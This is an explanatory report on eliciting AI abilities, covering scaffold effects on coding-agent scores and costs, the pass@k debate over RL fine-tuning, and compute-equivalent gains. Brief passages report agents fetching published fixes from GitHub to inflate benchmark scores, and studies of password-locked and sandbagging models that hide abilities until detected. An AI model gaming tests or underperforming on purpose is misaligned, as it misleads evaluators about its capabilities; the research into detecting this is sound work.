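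Internet access can also inflate scores. Liu and Han found that, in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. They discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet.

#### Different tasks and budgets

Scaffold rankings can change from one kind of task to another. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks, once in Anthropic's own scaffold and once in a neutral one. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks that involved existing software projects and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. Across all 80 tasks, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving an average difference of about 1 point. The contest result is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 44.7 points.

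Results in other fields are mixed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found gaps of up to 12.7 points between models on 65 tasks in making software run faster, but no significant difference between scaffolds. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that in scientific work, some models did better with Claude Code than with Codex, while others did worse, and that the effect also varied by field. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of programming requests on the same project. None of the three scaffolds it tried gave any of its four models a higher success rate than mini-SWE-agent did.

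A scaffold's benefit also depends on the budget. The same context management added 35.7 points in the small window but only 2.7 in the large one, so two accurate studies could reach opposite conclusions about whether it is worth building.

#### Which models and scaffolds the researchers chose

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are of similar strength. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the barest scaffold to the fullest added 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were 2.5 to 5.0 points apart.

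That comparison depends heavily on which models and scaffolds Zhang and colleagues chose. Their models were close together on a coding leaderboard, which keeps the gap between models small. Their barest scaffold also did not retry failed actions or compress the conversation. By contrast, Liu and Han cite another benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds and 16.8 points across twelve models.

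Zhang and colleagues report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is a single attempt out of 200.

#### Chance

An agent run twice on the same tasks often gets different results. Liu and Han measured how often this happens and used it as a baseline for judging the effect of changing scaffolds. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs without changing anything.

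On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. No scaffold consistently did best. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

Four of the models also ran on a larger set of up to 445 tasks. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on a single model were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

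Some pairings of model and scaffold did show real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds on the larger set. This may be partly because OpenCode does not continue a reply that hits the length limit. Thirty-four of its runs ended that way, and 33 failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

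Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. They recommend that anyone who reports a scaffold effect also report a repeat run. Zhang and colleagues propose that every score come with a "harness card" listing the scaffold's tools, limits, memory rules and checks. A card would have shown that the 99.9% and the 7.8% came from different setups. It would not show that a lead was due to chance, so repeat runs would still be needed.

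### What scaffolds do to cost

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different amounts of text. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also failed in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for instance, tended to idle until time ran out.

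Liu and Han found smaller differences between scaffolds when they counted money instead of tokens. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Each task that GLM-5.3-Flash solved cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not detectably improve its success rate. Differences can be smaller in money because most of the text an agent sends has already been processed by the model, and developers charge less for repeated text. In the study, one developer charged 28.7% of its normal input price for repeated text and another charged 3.3%.

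The repetition comes from the loop itself. At every step, the scaffold sends its fixed instructions and the conversation so far. If the instructions take *P* tokens, each step adds *h* tokens to the history, and the agent takes *n* steps, the total input is roughly

*nP* + *h* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows with the square of that number. A scaffold with short instructions can therefore use more tokens in total if it takes enough extra steps. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take 16,600 tokens, against 800 for mini-SWE-agent, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code averaged 104. If each step added 1,000 tokens to the history, a figure chosen for illustration, the formula would give about 10.0 million tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 7.1 million for Claude Code. The real totals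 differ because Claude Code condenses long histories and keeps the model's reasoning in them, but Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent did use the most tokens with this model.

Models sometimes solve tasks at lower cost in their developer's own scaffold. Arjmandi found that with Claude Opus 4.8, a solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the neutral scaffold as in Anthropic's. With GPT-5.5, it cost about 1.2 times as much in the neutral scaffold as in OpenAI's. For a team with a fixed budget, these savings can matter more than a point or two of accuracy because the team can spend them on more tasks or on second attempts at failed ones.

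## Fine-tuning, and how to tell whether an ability was latent or newly taught

When fine-tuning or reinforcement learning raises a model's score, as in the earlier multiplication example, the training may have elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters for the pace of AI because elicitation can only bring a model up to the limit of its existing abilities. Developers who get near that limit need a better base model to go further. If training can teach new abilities, they can keep improving the same base model for as long as they have suitable tasks and computing power.

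Experiments have found that fine-tuning can both draw out latent abilities and teach new ones. Reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Training on tasks just beyond the model's reach, or on tasks with many rounds of action and feedback, can extend the range of problems it can solve.

### How the two kinds of training change a model

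To fine-tune a model on demonstrations, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as 500 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability that the model gives to each token of each solution. The model then tends to approach new problems in the same way.

The effect of the demonstrations depends on what the model could already do. A model that can do the algebra but usually guesses may only need demonstrations showing that the task calls for written steps. A model that was never trained on a certain theorem can learn it from solutions that use it.

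Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks requires a way to check answers, such as a known result or a set of program tests, but not worked solutions.

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say eight.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

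In GRPO, a common version of the method, the size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt gets all eight wrong 92% of the time.

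Reinforcement learning therefore needs the model to succeed occasionally, which suggests that it mainly amplifies what a model can already do. But it could also build new abilities gradually. Practice on easier problems changes the model, which may then be able to solve harder ones. Programs that learned Go and Atari games by reinforcement learning, often from scratch, found strategies that nobody had shown them.

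In Interconnects, Lambert supports the first view by comparing amounts of training data. Developers once fine-tuned models on as many as 14.3 million worked mathematics examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives far better results. The smaller set contains much less mathematics, so most of the skill probably came from pre-training. Lambert concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

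### Measuring reliability and coverage with pass@k

Researchers try to separate the two explanations by giving the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It measures the model's reliability when *k* is one, and comes closer to measuring coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all, when *k* is in the hundreds.

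Running exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead run a larger number, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 5%. Its pass@10 is

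1 − C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − 0.584 = 0.416,

or about 42%. A model's score on a whole test is the average over the problems.

The curves of two systems can cross as *k* grows. On a test of 100 problems, a base model might have a 10% chance per attempt on 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. After training, it might have an 80% chance on 50 problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 40 problems on average and the base model 8. With nine attempts, the trained model would solve 50 and the base model 49. With ten, the base model would be ahead, at 52, and with more attempts it would approach 80. In this example, training made the model far more useful to someone who asks once but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

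### The finding that base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings like this in real models. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually moved ahead with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

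One experiment tracked a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training. The training set had 2,000 competition problems, and the test set had 821 others.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
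| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

Other checks supported the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

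Yue and colleagues suggest that the cause is the enormous number of texts a language model could write. Training can only reward attempts the model makes, and nearly all follow patterns learned in pre-training. An attempt that departs far from those patterns is usually nonsense and gets no reward.

Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning did not have this limit. Developers fine-tuned a model of the same size on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the fine-tuned model beat its base model at every number of attempts. The demonstrations seem to have taught it something new.

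A high pass@256 is of limited use when the correct attempt is hard to identify. Tests can pick out the one correct program in 256 attempts, but in mathematics someone who doesn't know the answer has no easy way to find the correct attempt, and majority voting will usually choose a different answer. An ability that appears once in hundreds of attempts is latent only in a loose sense, and the trained model is better for most users.

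### Three replies

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Competition answers are often short integers, so a model can get one right by luck or through mistakes that cancel out. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that correct answers reached this way inflate the base models' scores at large *k*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and used a smaller DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning.

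The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on the stricter measure the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was smaller on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva, perhaps because the training had covered only mathematics problems with integer answers.

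Rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often, and so earns more reward on average. But when Wen and colleagues repeated the training, a substantial share of the model's correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning, even though it had learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck. They read their base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and for 24 out of 25 problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024 they found one for five out of six. These samples are small but were read by people, whereas Wen and colleagues used a model to judge many solutions. Its verdicts were sometimes inconsistent, so Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, and they got the same overall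 result however they combined the verdicts. Their reply covers only mathematics, though, and Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

#### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that earlier experiments covered a single field and stopped before the models had explored much. They trained for longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, though Wen and colleagues say they also acknowledged some loss of coverage. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron*, a study whose trained model kept its lead on a programming test even with many attempts. These results conflict with the table above, in which more training reduced coverage.

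*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the length of training could matter. Du and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into interpretable features. In a small Qwen model, early training mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of a new step, and it raised the share of answers that were both right and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers strengthened the same features directly in the untrained model, its score rose to 19.2%. The share of right answers in any format changed much less, so much of the apparent progress came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

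After another 2,000 steps, the share of right answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This looks like a real improvement in reasoning, though not necessarily a new ability. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

#### Controlled pre-training

Outsiders usually don't know what a developer's base model saw in pre-training, so it is hard for them to tell whether a later ability is new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training their own small models, with 100 million weights each, on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths and counted a solution as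 correct only if every step was right. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the earlier study.)

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 when the training problems required 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the model had seen before. Training on these problems helped even on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations was less effective, probably because the model seldom earned any reward.

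Reinforcement learning also required some exposure during pre-training. When the researchers moved the problems to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if 0.1% or less of the pre-training data used that setting. It worked with 1%, even on the longest problems, although the pre-training examples in that setting needed only two operations.

This does much to reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, so reinforcement learning had little left to add. Studies of unfamiliar tasks found that it could add a lot. But the models were tiny and the problems artificial, and finding the edge of a commercial model's competence is harder than counting the operations in a problem.

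### The dispute in late 2026

Results are still mixed on whether fine-tuning teaches new abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning and concluded that the method does not expand what a model can do. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, the size of an AIME test, so the decline may be a single problem.

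For agents, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite. Its trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several models, on tasks that included a navigation game and programming with feedback. Yue and colleagues had suggested that multi-turn training might overcome the limit they found, because the agent gets new information from its environment at each step.

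More detailed rewards can also help a model that is stuck at a low score. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stayed at about 10% on a reasoning task when it was rewarded for the final answer. When the researchers rewarded each correct step, the score rose to over 90%, and some of the solutions differed from those the researchers had prepared. This method requires someone to know what a correct step looks like. It also gives the model more information about the task than a right-or-wrong score does, which makes the training more like teaching.

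The claim that ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar problems mostly improves reliability has held up well, but reinforcement learning now seems able to extend a model's abilities in some cases. All of these studies used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and most used much smaller ones. It is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest commercial models, which developers train on far more tasks.

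### The same test applied to scaffolds

A better scaffold could also make a system more reliable without extending the range of tasks it can do. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to repeatedly rewrite smaller models' scaffolds, keeping the versions that scored best. They then compared the rewritten scaffolds with the originals over many attempts. They also ran the original scaffold with a larger model or a higher reasoning setting as a stronger point of comparison.

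On LawBench, where a model reads a case and names the criminal charges, the smaller model in the rewritten scaffold scored 16.05 points higher than a much larger model in the original scaffold when each had one attempt, but 4 points lower when each had 64.

| Model and scaffold | LawBench, pass@1 | LawBench, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 18.86% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, rewritten | 44.00% | 56% |
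| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 27.95% | 60% |

Most of the rewritten scaffold's gain came from cases the small model could already solve. Over 64 attempts, the model solved 7 cases that it had never solved with the original scaffold and failed 4 that it had. The 49 cases it solved with both scaffolds account for 21 of the 25 points it gained when allowed one attempt.

On harder tasks, the scaffolds did not match the stronger systems. Across all 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, Qwen3-8B in a rewritten scaffold did about as well as Qwen3-32B in the original. On the hard questions, the smaller model solved 70.7% to 73.2% within 128 attempts in rewritten scaffolds and 70.7% in the original, while the larger model solved 78.0%. Kim and colleagues then rewrote the scaffold again using more hard questions for practice. The smaller model's pass@1 on hard questions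 rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost matching the larger model, but it solved no more of them within 128 attempts. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, so the remaining gap may be only two questions, though none of the 40 scaffolds from one full run closed it.

Sometimes a scaffold did make a new problem solvable. One HotpotQA question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched once, then used the question itself as its second search query. In 128 attempts, it never found the article on George Litto, the producer. The rewritten scaffold instead searched for the linking name it had just identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

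This case shows a limit of pass@k as a test for missing abilities. Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts with the original scaffold, but the same weights answered the question almost every time once the search changed. Repeated sampling with one method tests only what the model can do with that method. The same caution applies to the base models in the dispute over reinforcement learning, because Yue and colleagues tested them with a plain prompt and no examples.

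Scaffolds rewritten for particular tasks can also perform worse on others. Kim and colleagues tested the rewritten scaffold for text classification on three new datasets, and at 64 attempts it scored 6 to 11 points below the original on all of them. One reason was that its code allowed several labels per answer when a task had many short labels, which suited LawBench but gave wrong answers on a banking test that accepts exactly one.

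### How much the model has to learn from the data

Another approach is to measure how much information the training supplies. In an extreme case, it supplies no answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on labels the models had produced themselves. Their software searched for labels that the model could easily predict from one another and that followed simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true.

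On two tests, judging solutions to GSM8K problems and spotting common misconceptions, this method worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels. Prompting alone had often done no better than chance. On a third task, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, the method scored 80%, while people scored about 60%. Since nobody had supplied the answers, the models must already have had most of the ability these tasks required.

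The researchers also built a task on which the method had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. A model cannot infer such a preference, and after training on its own labels it did no better than chance. Teaching the model this preference would require correct labels.

Most training falls between these extremes. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much a model learns from a set of labelled examples. They explain it with an example in which Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same training procedure. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob.

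1. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions. If the model already expects that answer, she needs to send very little. If the answer surprises the model, she needs more bits.
2. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
3. They continue through the rest of the data, and Alice's messages get shorter as the model learns.

The excess description length is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus the number needed to send the same quantity of new answers using the fully trained model. For *n* examples,

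excess = (sum of the model's losses on each example before training on it) − *n* × (the final model's average loss on new examples),

where the loss is the number of bits needed to encode an answer. The difference is the information that the model absorbed and can use on new cases.

In an illustrative example, Alice sends the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. At first the model can only guess, so each answer takes 1 bit. After training, each new answer takes 0.1 bits, so 1,000 answers would take 100 bits. If the model reaches 0.1 bits after only 10 examples, Alice sends 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits, an excess of 9. If the number of bits per answer instead falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, averaging 0.55, she sends 550 bits, an excess of 450. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases. But the small excess in the first case suggests that the examples pointed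 the model to something it already knew, while in the second the model had to learn the task from the data.

If the answers are random, the model learns nothing it can apply to new questions. Alice sends about 1,000 bits and each new answer still takes 1 bit, so the excess is close to zero even if the model memorises its training data.

The measure needs only the losses recorded during training and a separate set of test questions, but its result depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples. Learning the expected answer format can also produce a quick early gain that has little to do with the ability itself. No fixed number of bits separates drawing out an ability from teaching it. Donoway and colleagues instead distinguish the two by how they behave as researchers change the amount of training, and say earlier experiments had shown this difference. Because the measure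 requires labelled answers, it does not directly settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts.

### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

All of these methods give indirect evidence of whether an ability was present. Researchers can check an elicitation technique more directly by trying it on a model whose ability they have hidden. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to imitate a weaker model unless given a password. A few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers could only score the model's answers.

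*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the test harder by adding models whose internal activity is disrupted when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only fine-tuning recovered it from these new models.

More recently, researchers have looked for the hidden ability inside the model. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They instructed four open models to answer general-knowledge questions honestly, then gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. When a model underperformed, the activity of related heads became less closely linked. In all four models, switching off the heads that changed most recovered more of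 the suppressed performance than switching off random heads. Switching off the most-changed heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

The researchers needed examples of each model both trying and underperforming to choose those heads. A tester with an unfamiliar model may have only one kind of example and not know which. Planted abilities may also be easier to recover than natural ones, because a short round of training hid them and another short round may undo that. A technique that fails on a locked model is clearly inadequate, but one that succeeds could still miss a natural ability.

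## What the gains are worth in training compute and in months of progress

A gain of 20 points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of 5 points on a coding test. To compare elicitation methods on one scale, researchers estimate how much extra training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) would have brought the same improvement. By the best-known estimates, some methods improve results as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would, which is equivalent to one to two years of growth in the largest training runs. Those estimates come from models of 2020 to 2023 and apply to particular tasks, so they overstate how far elicitation advances AI as a whole.

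### How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

Tom Davidson and three co-authors defined the compute-equivalent gain in the 2023 survey that Epoch AI summarised.

1. Take a model that used training compute *C*, and test it with the elicitation method.
2. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model of the same family would need to reach the same score without the method.
3. Divide the second figure by the first: gain = *C′* / *C*.

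OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of weights. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the version with 6.7 billion weights scored higher with solved examples in its prompt than the version with 175 billion weights did without them. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute (175 / 6.7), and the smaller one beat it, so adding examples was equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 26 times. On two other tests, adding examples only lifted the smaller model past the version with 13 billion weights, equivalent to about 2 times as much compute.

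Often no two models match so closely, and the survey has to estimate the gain from a trend. In one case, OpenAI fine-tuned a model, called a verifier, to pick the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. OpenAI then had people mark every step of the training solutions, which raised the score by 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with about 200 times the pre-training compute of another scored 20 points higher. If the score rises by the same number of points every time compute doubles, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

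### Five types of method

The survey sorts the methods into five types. The table gives one example of each and names the model used for the estimate. The one-time cost is a share of the compute used for pre-training, and the running cost is a multiple of what the model cost to run before the method was applied.

| Type | Example | Model | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
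| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | GPT-J | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions | GPT-3.5 | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
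| Choosing among solutions | A verifier rates 100 attempts | GPT-3 | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | LLaMA, 13 billion weights | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's main finding was that some methods offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only the computation for fine-tuning and excludes human work, which can be considerable. The improved verifier needed 800,000 labels, which would take a person more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. The figure also excludes the running cost, which matters little for showing once that a model can do a task but a great deal to a company with millions of users.

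Some of the methods can't advance the leading models. For example, fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations requires a larger model, so it helps smaller models catch up.

### Why the largest figures are doubtful

Davidson and his co-authors took their results from papers that introduced new methods and ran no experiments themselves. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does well. The highest gain in the survey's summary table, more than 3,900, comes from people's ratings of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to earn high ratings. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language tests.

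A high figure can also mean that extra training compute does little to improve scores on that test. Google fine-tuned PaLM on cleaned-up scientific papers and took a vote among many of its answers. The trend method puts the combined gain at 6 on GSM8K and at 1.2 million on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The survey calls some of its estimates for this model implausibly high and suggests that the assumed trend is wrong.

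The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on which models are compared. On GSM8K, it improved the PaLM model with 62 billion weights more than moving to the one with 540 billion did, a gain worth about 9 times the training compute. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the additional compute helped less than it could have. When Epoch AI repeated the estimate in its survey with a better-trained family of models from Anthropic, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 times on seven of eight tests. (The eighth gave no usable figure because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.) Most of these tests also involved less arithmetic, so better training explains only part of the difference.

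### Converting compute into time

If training compute grows by a factor *g* every year, a compute-equivalent gain *G* is worth

years = ln *G* / ln *g*.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts growth in the training compute of the largest runs at fivefold a year. At that rate, a gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute is worth one year of growth, a tenfold gain about 1.4 years, and a twentyfold gain about 1.9 years.

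This treats compute as the only thing that improves from one model to the next. Developers also find better training algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose these make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. Ordinary models then improve as if their compute grew 15-fold a year, and they catch up with an enhanced older model much sooner.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Months, if only compute grows (5 times a year) | Months, if algorithms also improve (15 times a year) |
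|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 22 | 13 |

Assuming a slower growth rate can also make a gain look like more progress than it is. The best models are not always the ones trained with the most compute, and Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. At that pace, a gain of 5 would be worth more than three and a half years of compute growth. Few people would call it three and a half years of progress, because the leading models of that period improved a great deal by other means.

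Even with the right growth rate, the result applies only to the task measured. Toolformer gained the equivalent of more than 20 times the compute on mathematics, but its translations did not improve significantly even though it had a translation tool. That much extra pre-training compute, nearly two years of growth, would normally have helped with both. A method worth one year also puts a model a year ahead only once, so progress stays faster only if people keep finding new methods that add to the old ones.

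### What happens when people combine methods

The few results on combining methods show gains far smaller than multiplying the individual gains would give. If gains multiplied, six methods each worth 5 times the compute would together be worth more than 15,000 times. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, added six techniques one after another to a model with 1 billion weights. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. By the survey's estimate, all six together were worth about 6 times the compute.

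In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn the separate gains into a yearly rate. They published it for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, because a released or stolen model may become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it.

1. They reduced each published gain to a guess for an "average task". Web browsing seemed worth 20 on answering questions but less elsewhere, so they counted it as 8.
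2. Within each type of method, they shrank later gains to allow for overlap. Toolformer's gain of 7 came on top of 9 from earlier tools, and they gave it an exponent of 0.3, for a total of 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.
3. They sorted the totals for the five types from largest to smallest, *C₀* to *C₄*, and combined them with steadily smaller exponents:

total gain = *C₀* × *C₁*^0.6 × *C₂*^0.36 × *C₃*^0.216 × *C₄*^0.13.

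The last totals in the table are 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying them together would give about 860 million. The formula gives about 45,000, which still equals almost seven years of compute growth at 5 times a year.

The formula implies that the total gain grew about tenfold a year. That figure depends heavily on the constant 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues chose largely by judgement. Growth would be about fourfold a year with a constant of 0.3 and about fortyfold with 0.8. The table also has unexplained steps. For example, the total for training data jumps from 30 to 134 at a method that should have added nothing under Lifland and colleagues' own setting.

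They list reasons their estimate could be too high or too low. People were spending increasing amounts of computation on running these methods, so part of the growth reflects a larger budget. (LATS took about 168 times as much computation to run as a single attempt, twice the survey's estimate.) The gains probably have a ceiling too, since no amount of elicitation would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. On the other hand, LATS and the simple ReAct loop combined better than expected on HotpotQA. Their separate gains of about 400 and 4 multiply to 1,600, but the measured combined gain was roughly 1,850.

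Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They conclude that existing data is insufficient and tentatively recommend that future work track performance instead of converting it into compute. I would go further and read the forecast as evidence of how little anyone knew about combining methods, because a defensible change to one constant shifts the yearly rate by a factor of ten.

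### METR's measurement on one base model

METR's 2024 experiment avoids some of these problems because it kept GPT-4's base model fixed and measured the methods together. OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, and METR's own work added another 8, though that smaller gain could be due to chance.

METR also ran its most elaborate agent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that switching that agent to GPT-4 helped about as much as OpenAI's post-training had. The 2023 survey estimates that GPT-4 used about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, though OpenAI has not published either figure. By that rough estimate, OpenAI's post-training was worth about 10 times the compute on these tasks, or 1.4 years of growth in training compute at 5 times a year. If points convert to compute at a constant rate, METR's extra 8 points were worth about 2 times the compute, or five months, though they may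 have been worth nothing.

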